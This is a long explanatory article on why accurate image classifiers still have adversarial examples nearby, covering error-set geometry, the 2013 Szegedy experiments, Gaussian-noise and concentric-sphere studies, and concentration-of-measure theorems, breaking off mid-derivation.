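# Why accurate neural networks still fail on rare adversarial inputs

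## What is the puzzle?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning system labels it wrongly, though a person would still give it the same label as before. In the best-known cases, the original input is a picture that a neural network (a program with many adjustable weights, set by training on examples) labels correctly. Someone changes the pixel values by amounts the eye can hardly detect, and the network labels the new picture as something unrelated, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and made one from every image they tried. The weakness remains after a decade of work on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks to be far less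 robust than human vision.

The networks of 2013 made few mistakes on new, ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues could not see how a network that had learned its task so well could misclassify a nearly identical version of practically every image it got right.

### Images as points in a space

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with an intensity between 0 and 1. If those numbers are treated as coordinates, the picture is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Colour takes three numbers per pixel, so the 32 × 32 photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection are points in 3,072 dimensions, and the 224 × 224 photographs that many larger classifiers take as input are points in 150,528 dimensions. Recognisable pictures occupy a very small part of such a space, and nearly all points in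 it look like television static.

The classifier divides the space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface on which the prediction changes. For an input x, the classifier computes a score for every class and rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Each number, written p(c | x), is treated as the probability of class c given x. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence score. This definition does not guarantee that answers with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time.

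Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Since a network could memorise its training images, researchers judge it on a separate test set. The usual account, for instance in the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, assumes that training and test data come independently from the same distribution. The generalisation error is the error rate over an endless stream of further examples from that distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, but for a finished classifier a test set estimates it as a poll estimates an average. On the 10,000 test digits of MNIST, a measured error rate of 1.5% has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. A network generalises if it does about as well on such new inputs as on the training inputs. Because this reasoning depends on the shared distribution,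 a test score is no evidence about inputs that come from somewhere else.

The size of a change to an image is measured with a norm, which is a measure of length. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a study allows in its chosen norm. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for preferring the L-infinity norm. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes that stay below this limit at every pixel. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 today is larger, at 8/255. Changing all 3,072 pixel values in an image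 by that amount gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Neither norm measures what people see. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that people don't notice. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to compute and because a small enough budget does keep the picture looking the same.

### The error set, its probability and its distance

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, introduced a notation in which the problem takes one line to state. Let E, the error set, be all the inputs on which the classifier is wrong. Two quantities describe it:

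- μ(E) is the probability that an input drawn at random from the data distribution falls in E. This is the error rate.
- d(x, E) is the distance from a particular input x to the nearest point of E. If the classifier is already wrong on x, the distance is zero.

The phenomenon is that for very accurate classifiers, where μ(E) is small, d(x, E) is also small for most x.

Choosing a budget ε turns the distance into a score. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial robustness as the probability that a random input has d(x, E) > ε. The share of test images that meet this condition is the robust accuracy. Computing d(x, E) exactly is easy only for simple classifiers. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold, so its boundary is a flat plane and a one-line formula gives the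 distance to it. A network's boundary bends, so researchers have to search for errors near x with an attack, an algorithm that looks for a change that makes the classifier go wrong. If the attack finds an error, d(x, E) is no larger than the distance to that error. If it fails, a better attack might still find one, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true figure.

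*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sets out three ways to define a wrong answer on an altered input. One can compare the classifier's answer on the altered input x′ with the true label of x′, the true label of the original input x, or the classifier's own answer on x. The three comparisons agree if the classifier was right about x and the change didn't alter the true label. But if the allowed change is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that correctly changes its answer from 3 to 8 fails the second and third comparisons. Only failing the first always means a real mistake, but that comparison needs a true label for every altered image, and according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), such labels usually do not exist. Researchers commonly assume that the allowed change is too small to alter the true label.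 Ford and colleagues make that assumption explicitly, and it is hard to dispute for changes the eye can barely detect.

Test error estimates μ(E), because it is the share of draws from the data distribution that land in E. It does not measure the distance d(x, E). *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a small example in which the test error is zero but errors lie very close to the images. Each image shows either one vertical line or one horizontal line. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels and ignores the line gets every image right. For images of 28 × 28 pixels and a = 0.001, subtracting slightly more than 0.001 from each pixel of a vertical-line image reverses the classifier's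 answer, and the L2 length of that change is only about 0.028. Turning the picture into a real horizontal-line image would take a change of length about 7.3, more than 250 times as much. A smaller a can bring the nearest error as close as one likes while the test error stays at zero, and no other linear classifier with zero error is more robust on this task.

A classifier can also be robust but inaccurate. One that gives the same answer to every input never changes its prediction, however much the input changes, but it is useless. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that error rate and robustness are distinct properties of a classifier. Their example, in which the classifier relies on brightness where a person would look at the line, is contrived and its fault is obvious. But it shows that an excellent test score alone does not show how far away the nearest error is.

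### What the experiments of 2013 found

Before 2013, many researchers assumed that a network which generalises well would also correctly classify images very close to its training images. Szegedy and colleagues described this as a smoothness assumption: the network should keep giving high probability to the correct class within some small radius of an image, because imperceptible changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. They tested the assumption by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the network misclassify it.

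Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 length such that the classifier assigns x + r to class l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised the sum of two terms: the size of r multiplied by a constant c, and the network's loss for label l at x + r. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the image towards the wrong class. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, solves this for a given c while keeping the pixels in the allowed range, and an outer search adjusts c so that the image ends up in class l. For a network, the result only approximates the smallest change.

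Szegedy and colleagues ran the search against several digit classifiers. Two were small networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 sigmoid units each (a sigmoid unit squashes its input smoothly into a fixed range). Both classified every training image correctly. For each classifier, they reported the average distortion that reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%, with each image changed in its own way. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 length.

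| Digit classifier | Test error | Average distortion for 0% accuracy | Same as L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 + 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 + 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear top layer | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

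On the 256-step scale of an ordinary grey image, 0.058 and 0.065 are about 15 and 17 steps per pixel. The altered digits look slightly dirty but remain legible. The real data in the table also show the same pattern as the toy case with line images. The first linear classifier makes more than four times as many test errors as the 100-unit network, yet its nearest errors are about equally far away. The classifier with by far the worst test score needs the largest change to make it fail.

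AlexNet, a larger network and the leading photograph classifier of the time, was also fragile. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, roughly a tenth of the figure for digits. In the examples shown, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

Later work suggests that these distances are slightly too large and that even nearer errors exist. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a search that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps to where that flat boundary would be. On one fully connected digit network, the search needed an average change of 11% of the image's own length, against 12% for the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues. On a convolutional digit network, the figures were 20% and 25% respectively.

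Random noise does much less harm than tailored changes. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel, which is as large as the whole range from blank to full ink and about sixteen times the distortion of the tailored changes. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. With milder noise, of standard deviation 0.1, neither sigmoid network made any mistakes on the training images, although tailored changes of little more than half that size had made both networks fail every time. The failures therefore depend heavily on the direction of the change as well as its size, and a random direction is almost always harmless. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image.

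Some adversarial changes made against one network also fool a network that never saw its training examples, which overfitting to those examples cannot explain. To test whether the flaws were accidents of a particular training run, researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second, then made adversarial versions of the test digits against the first network and showed them to the other two. The network that shared the first one's training data got 26.2% of them wrong. The network trained on the other half got only 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. The carry-over between training sets was thus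 far from complete and depended heavily on the size of the change.

The 2013 figures don't include the networks' confidence in their wrong answers, since a search for the smallest change tends to stop near the boundary, where the classes are almost tied. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this confidence using a cruder, faster attack that moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a stronger type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs, assigning an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The ε used for the digits is about four times the average distortion in the 2013 experiments, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can easily read the altered digits.

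### The contradiction, and a first guess

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the existence of adversarial inputs appears to contradict the networks' ability to generalise. They asked how a network that does well on new images can fail on images that people cannot tell from ordinary ones. They suggested that adversarial inputs may be extremely improbable, so that they rarely or never appear in a test set, yet "dense" like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every test case.

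The comparison is to fractions on the number line. There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close they are. Yet a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction, because the fractions, although infinitely many, take up no length. A set can therefore be vanishingly rare and still come arbitrarily close to every point. Szegedy and colleagues gave no argument that a network's mistakes are arranged this way. They acknowledged that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial inputs appear, and left that question to future research.

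Their evidence that adversarial inputs are rare was indirect. The low test error shows that the network seldom misclassifies natural digits, and the noise experiments show that random changes seldom cause a mistake unless they are very large. Neither result is a count of adversarial inputs, and the two refer to different populations, natural digits and noisy copies of a digit. The frequency of mistakes can differ greatly between populations, so any statement about how often adversarial inputs occur needs a reference distribution, the population from which inputs are assumed to be drawn.

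The passage combines three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. One is whether μ(E) can be small while d(x, E) is also small for most x. This is a question of geometry and probability that can be answered without training a network. The line images give one example where both are small, but it is artificial and doesn't show how generally this happens or how close the errors must be to most inputs.

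How often such inputs occur for an actual network has to be measured. A proof that mistakes can be both rare and nearby doesn't give their frequency, and neither does an attack that succeeds on every test image. Such an attack shows that at least one error lies within the allowed distance of each image, but not whether errors fill a thousandth of that region or far less.

The last question is why trained networks make mistakes on inputs so close to the data. People recognise objects well without failing on the same altered pictures, which suggests that good recognition does not require these mistakes. Some further cause must therefore lie in the data, the networks or the way people train them. Researchers have proposed many causes but have not agreed on one. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the field had reached no consensus, and Gorton and Lewis said the same of the basic mechanism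 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues called the origins of the phenomenon mysterious.

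## Can mistakes be both rare and close to almost every input?

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) uses the comparison with fractions to construct a classifier. The classifier is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational number, that is, every fraction. Fractions take up no length on the number line, so the error rate μ(E) is zero. They also lie arbitrarily close to every number, so the distance d(x, E) from any number x to the set of errors E is zero too.

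Mistakes can therefore, in principle, be both as rare as possible and as close as possible. Tanay and Griffin did not think this explained anything about networks, because it gives no reason why training would produce such a strange rule. They favoured the explanation that an ordinary boundary runs close to the data. Their doubt was justified, since a network of the usual kind cannot follow such a rule.

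### Why errors cannot be literally dense

Suppose a network labels an image correctly and gives the right class a probability of 97%. The network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so a small enough change to the image changes the scores too little for another class to overtake the right one. Some ball around the image therefore contains no errors. In the example with fractions, by contrast, every interval around a number contains errors, however short the interval is.

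The error-free ball may be extremely small. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change to its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. If one ignores the network's normalisation steps, a lead of 10 in the raw class scores then guarantees an error-free radius of only about 0.00001. This argument cannot rule out errors just beyond that radius, but as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, large limits do not prove that errors lie that close.

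Even with a continuous score, a classifier can make rare errors that lie arbitrarily close to every input, if all its correct answers are exact ties. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence and each enclosed in an interval, with length 0.005 for the first, 0.0025 for the second, and so on, halving each time. The intervals come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most 0.01. A continuous score can be positive inside the intervals and exactly zero, a tie, everywhere else. A classifier that is wrong only where this score is positive is right on at least 99% of the numbers, but has errors arbitrarily close to all of them.

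The structure of most image classifiers also prevents the region belonging to a class from being infinitely intricate. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a block with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2^N such blocks, a limit that *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) derives from the way flat cuts divide a space. Within a block, the boundary between any two classes is also flat. Each class's region is therefore made of finitely many flat-sided pieces, though *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*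 (2023) notes that the region may be neither convex nor connected.

In a ball around an image, small enough that every input in it has the same true label, a ReLU network's errors form finitely many flat-sided pieces. If the errors came arbitrarily close to every point of the ball, the pieces together with their sides would have to cover it. (This step fails with infinitely many pieces. The fractions, for example, come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but have zero total length.) Since the flat sides have no volume, the errors would fill the ball's entire volume, and the network would be wrong on practically every input in it. The digit networks of 2013 used sigmoid units, so their pieces are curved, but the argument from continuity covers all their answers that are not exact ties.

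### A single flat boundary is enough

The experiments showed only a weaker claim, that for some small ε, nearly every input has an error within distance ε. On a line, this takes many separate errors. For example, it takes at least 50 very narrow intervals, spread out between 0 and 1, to come within 0.01 of every number in that range. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors can all lie beyond one flat boundary and still be within a small distance of nearly every input.

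Ford and colleagues used a simple calculation to show this. It starts with a correctly classified image x₀ with n pixel values and makes noisy copies by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. It assumes that the noise does not change the true label. For a linear classifier, the errors are then all the points on the far side of a flat boundary, a half-space at distance d from x₀.

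A noisy copy is an error if the noise has carried it at least d in the direction of the boundary. The noise has n components, but only their combined movement in this one direction matters. That movement is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers whose squared weights add up to one, so it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. The error rate in noise is then μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

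d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability μ. It is negative when μ is less than one half, so d is positive.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the distance to the noisy copies does. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n terms that average σ², so a typical copy is about σ√n away. In three dimensions this is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For a photograph with 150,528 values it is about 38.8, more than 160 times that distance.

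The noise is long because it has a small component in each of thousands of directions. Only a tiny part of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attack puts its whole change into that direction. For the digits used in the 2013 experiments, noise of σ = 0.1 on 784 pixels has a typical length of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for the tailored changes that fooled the smaller sigmoid network. But the noise moves the image only about 0.1 in any particular direction.

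Lower error rates push the boundary away very slowly. The table applies the formula to noise of σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noisy copy is farther away by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Making errors ten million times rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, less than triples the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues also applied the formula to photographs with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), where a linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away. In a large photograph, a change of that length is almost invisible, even when the change is chosen to disturb the picture's visual structure as much as possible.

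### How closely trained networks follow the formula

A network's boundary is not flat, so the formula might not describe real classifiers well. Ford and colleagues tested it on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained adversarially, on perturbed images that an attack generates during training. The other two were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one normally and one with added noise.

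For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever it goes beyond the allowed distance. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away for every image. Most of the medians, each taken over a group of 50 images, were close to this prediction. The search did not go beyond a distance of 1, so they did not test the formula on errors farther away.

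Ford and colleagues also examined the boundary directly by plotting two-dimensional slices that each contain a test image, an error found by PGD and an error found in random noise. In some slices, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network misclassified about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the errors from noise. Each was about 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that differ between copies, so the random errors must have had some direction in common.

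The half-space prediction is less accurate for some other images. At σ = 0.04, a network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies of another CIFAR-10 image as frogs, and an attack aimed at that class found an error at distance 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, although its own formula yields 0.115 for these numbers. For a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as miniature poodles. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any class found an error at distance 0.024, where the network labelled the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one wrong class can therefore miss a much nearer error of another class. In some slices, noise errors also lie right next to a boundary that does not seem to come near the original image.

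The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level the network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training on the distance. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern. It resists small changes to each pixel, but in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy fell to 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attributed this to a shortcut that MNIST allows. A network can round each pixel to ink or blank paper, which removes small changes but makes the response to larger ones far from linear.

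For most of the networks tested, these results make it less surprising that adversarial examples are so close, given how often the networks fail in noise. The results do not explain why the networks fail in noise, and training on noisy images does not eliminate those failures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Errors also occur on many images, not only a few difficult ones. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand.

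### What holds for every classifier

The half-space formula covers only one shape of error set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, covers all shapes, but it bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the original image. If a noisy copy of x₀ lands in a set E with probability μ, where μ is less than one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to E is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, and the median distance equals it when E is a half-space.

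The theorem is related to the old problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, which a circle solves. Among sets with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when every point within a distance ε of the set is added. It follows that, for any ε, the probability that a noisy copy lies within ε of E is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). Setting this probability to one half gives the statement about the median as a special case.

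The classifier discussed earlier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Whatever the shape of its error set, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. Two independent noisy copies in 3,072 dimensions are about 7.8 apart, so nearly all copies are comparatively close to an error even though only 1% are errors themselves. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set whose probability is not negligible.

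By the inequality, of all the ways to arrange errors with a given probability, a half-space keeps them farthest from the typical noisy copy. Scattering the errors through the space can only reduce the median distance or leave it unchanged. Errors may therefore lie in the scattered "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, but such pockets aren't needed to explain why errors are so close.

However, the theorem does not limit how far the original image is from its nearest error. A classifier could be right on everything within 5.7 of x₀ and wrong on everything beyond. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 lie that far out, so its error rate in noise would be the same as in the example. Nearly all the noisy copies would be close to an error, as the theorem requires, but the original image would be 5.7 away from one. Ford and colleagues had to establish by measurement that clean images also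 have errors nearby.

They also measured distances from noisy images, by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and running PGD from every copy. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the largest value the inequality allows at the observed error rate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had increased this distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. Because the networks are so close to the limit, they could not become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors on them.

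### Two concentric spheres

Noisy copies of one image follow a different distribution from the images a classifier is meant to handle. Testing whether errors can be both rare and close to those images requires a formula for their distribution, and no one has one for photographs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore invented a task whose data distribution is known. They placed two spheres around the same centre in a 500-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, with both spheres equally likely, and the classifier has to decide which sphere the point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 solves the task perfectly.

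They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points. Then they tested it on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, and found no errors. Zero errors in 10 million draws implies, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about three in ten million on each sphere.

An attack still found errors. It started from a random point, took small steps that raised the loss, and moved the point back onto its original sphere after each step. Every classifier for this task needs a boundary between the spheres, within 0.3 of every point, so an attack that left the sphere could cross the boundary without finding a mistake. Points on the sphere are possible inputs with a known label, so errors found there are real mistakes. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among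 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Slices through the space help to explain why 20 million samples included none of these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is almost a perfect circle between the spheres. In a slice that includes a direction chosen by the attack, the boundary bulges outwards, and the network confidently assigns points more than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. In one slice along two such directions, it misclassifies the entire circle where the slice cuts the outer sphere. Together, these points occupy almost none of the sphere's surface, because a random point is very unlikely to have a large component in a given pair of directions.

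When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some. The mean distance to the nearest error settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and at 0.18 with 500.

Some researchers had supposed that adversarial examples must lie in regions where data are sparse. On the spheres, the probability is spread evenly over each surface and the errors lie on that surface, so *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) counted the experiment as a refutation. The experiment shows that adversarial examples don't have to lie in sparse regions, but most errors on other tasks may still lie there. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task and found adversarial errors almost everywhere in the input space. When they allowed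 only changes that kept the input on the data manifold, the thin part of the space where the task's images lie, 90% of these errors disappeared.

### Wrong coefficients that cancel out

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on the spheres, one whose mistakes they could work out from a formula. It has a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares its input. After a rotation of the coordinates, the network assigns a point z to the inner sphere if

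α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the coefficients α depend on the weights that training has set. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed by a different amount along each axis.

The network makes no mistakes exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If α₁ is greater than 1, for example, the point on the inner sphere with z₁ = 1 and all other coordinates zero gives a sum greater than 1, so the network classifies it as belonging to the outer sphere. If a coefficient is below 1/1.3², the network classifies some points on the outer sphere as belonging to the inner one.

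A random point practically never lies near one of these axes. On the inner sphere, its 500 squared coordinates add up to 1 and each contributes about 1/500 on average, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the coefficients. If that average is about 0.8 and the coefficients do not vary too widely, the network gets nearly every point right, because coefficients that are too high make up for others that are too low.

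Suppose a hypothetical network has 250 coefficients of 0.4 and 250 of 1.2. All of them are outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.8. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if the coordinates with the larger coefficient make up more than 75% of the squared length. Their usual share is about 50%, and the Gaussian approximation that Gilmer and colleagues used for such sums puts the probability of exceeding 75% at less than one in a trillion. But a rotation of 15 degrees is enough to raise a typical point's share from 50% to 75%, and on a sphere of radius 1 this moves the point only 0.26. So nearly every point has an error within about 0.26 of it, though a random sample would almost never contain one.

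The trained network behaved similarly. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training data to one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. At either error rate, a random test of any practical size would have found no errors.

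Such a network can even ignore much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, with 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that adds up the squares of only 38% of the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold has an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ on random points. Changing the other coordinates could never affect its answer.

### How far away the errors can be

The mistakes on the spheres are close for a reason that applies to any kind of classifier. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error there is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The proof starts from the fact that, among all sets covering a given share of the surface, a cap (the part sliced off by a flat cut) has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. This is a version of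 the isoperimetric inequality for spheres.

To estimate how far a typical point is from a cap, we can treat the cap's centre as the north pole. A random point's height above the equator is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n = 500, so nearly the whole surface lies in a narrow band around the equator. A cap that covers even a small share of the surface must therefore reach down close to this band. Its edge is at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, which is roughly the distance from a typical point to the cap.

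With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million limits it to 0.23. Errors 100,000 times rarer can be only a little more than twice as far away. The ReLU network's measured average was 0.18, so its errors were somewhat closer than an error rate of one in ten million would require. With 50,000 dimensions, both limits would be a tenth as large.

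Gilmer and colleagues compared trained networks with this limit by training 60 networks of three designs: the two-layer ReLU network, the quadratic network, and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million weights. They varied the number of training points and the random starting weights. At several stages of training, they measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error, as long as the error rate was high enough to estimate from a million samples. The average distance was always close to the theoretical maximum for the observed error rate. A few networks seemed to exceed the maximum slightly, which the researchers attributed to noise in the estimates and to attacks that missed the nearest error. At a given error rate on the spheres, a network's design made little difference to how close the errors were.

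The proof uses the exact shape of the spheres, so it does not directly apply to photographs, where errors of the same probability might be farther away. Similar results exist for wider families of distributions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews these results and describes how, if the distribution is concentrated and the classifier makes some errors, the average squared change an attacker needs to make per input value shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

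Even on the spheres, the limit applies only to a classifier that makes some mistakes. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the quadratic network an endless supply of new training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range. This network makes no errors on either sphere, which can be proved from its formula. In another run, they started with coefficients that were all correct and continued training. The average loss on test points fell while the worst loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall even as the network becomes wrong on points too rare to affect it.

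## Does high dimension make this unavoidable for real images?

In 2018 and 2019, several groups extended the result for the spheres to much broader families of data. Each proof assumes something about how the data fill the input space, so it applies to photographs only if they meet that assumption.

### What the theorems assume

An attacker with budget ε succeeds on exactly those inputs that lie within ε of the error set E. If E_ε denotes all such inputs, the share of vulnerable inputs is μ(E_ε). The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that any set of probability at least α can have after this expansion by ε. It follows that

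share of vulnerable inputs ≥ h(error rate, ε).

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) based *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* on this inequality, which holds for any data and any classifier. The inequality is useful only if h is large. To ensure this, they assumed that the data are concentrated, so that even a small set grows to cover nearly everything after a small expansion.

Images whose pixel values are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, fill a cube evenly and meet this assumption. By a standard theorem, if a set contains at least half of this cube, all but a fraction e^(−πr²) of the cube lies within distance r of the set. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the cube, the argument takes two steps, because the theorem requires a set that contains at least half.

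1. Expand the error set by 1.22, a distance for which e^(−πr²) is 0.93%. If the expanded set covered less than half of the cube, the points farther than 1.22 from every error would make up more than half. By the theorem, all but 0.93% of the cube would then lie within 1.22 of one of those points. The errors fill 1% of the cube, so at least one error would be that close to a point that is supposed to be farther away from every error. This is a contradiction, so the expanded set covers at least half.
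2. Expand the set by another 1.22. By the same theorem, it now covers more than 99% of the cube.

More than 99% of inputs therefore lie within 2.44 of an error, in any number of dimensions. On the usual 256-step scale, a change of that length averages about 11 steps per pixel value for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and 1.6 steps for a photograph with 150,528 values.

This argument needs some errors to start from. Dohmatob (2019) has the same requirement in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, which extends the result to the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed the requirement by counting any change in the classifier's answer as a success for the attacker. They assumed that inputs lie in the unit cube and that the probability density of a class never exceeds some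 limit U. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a different answer, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

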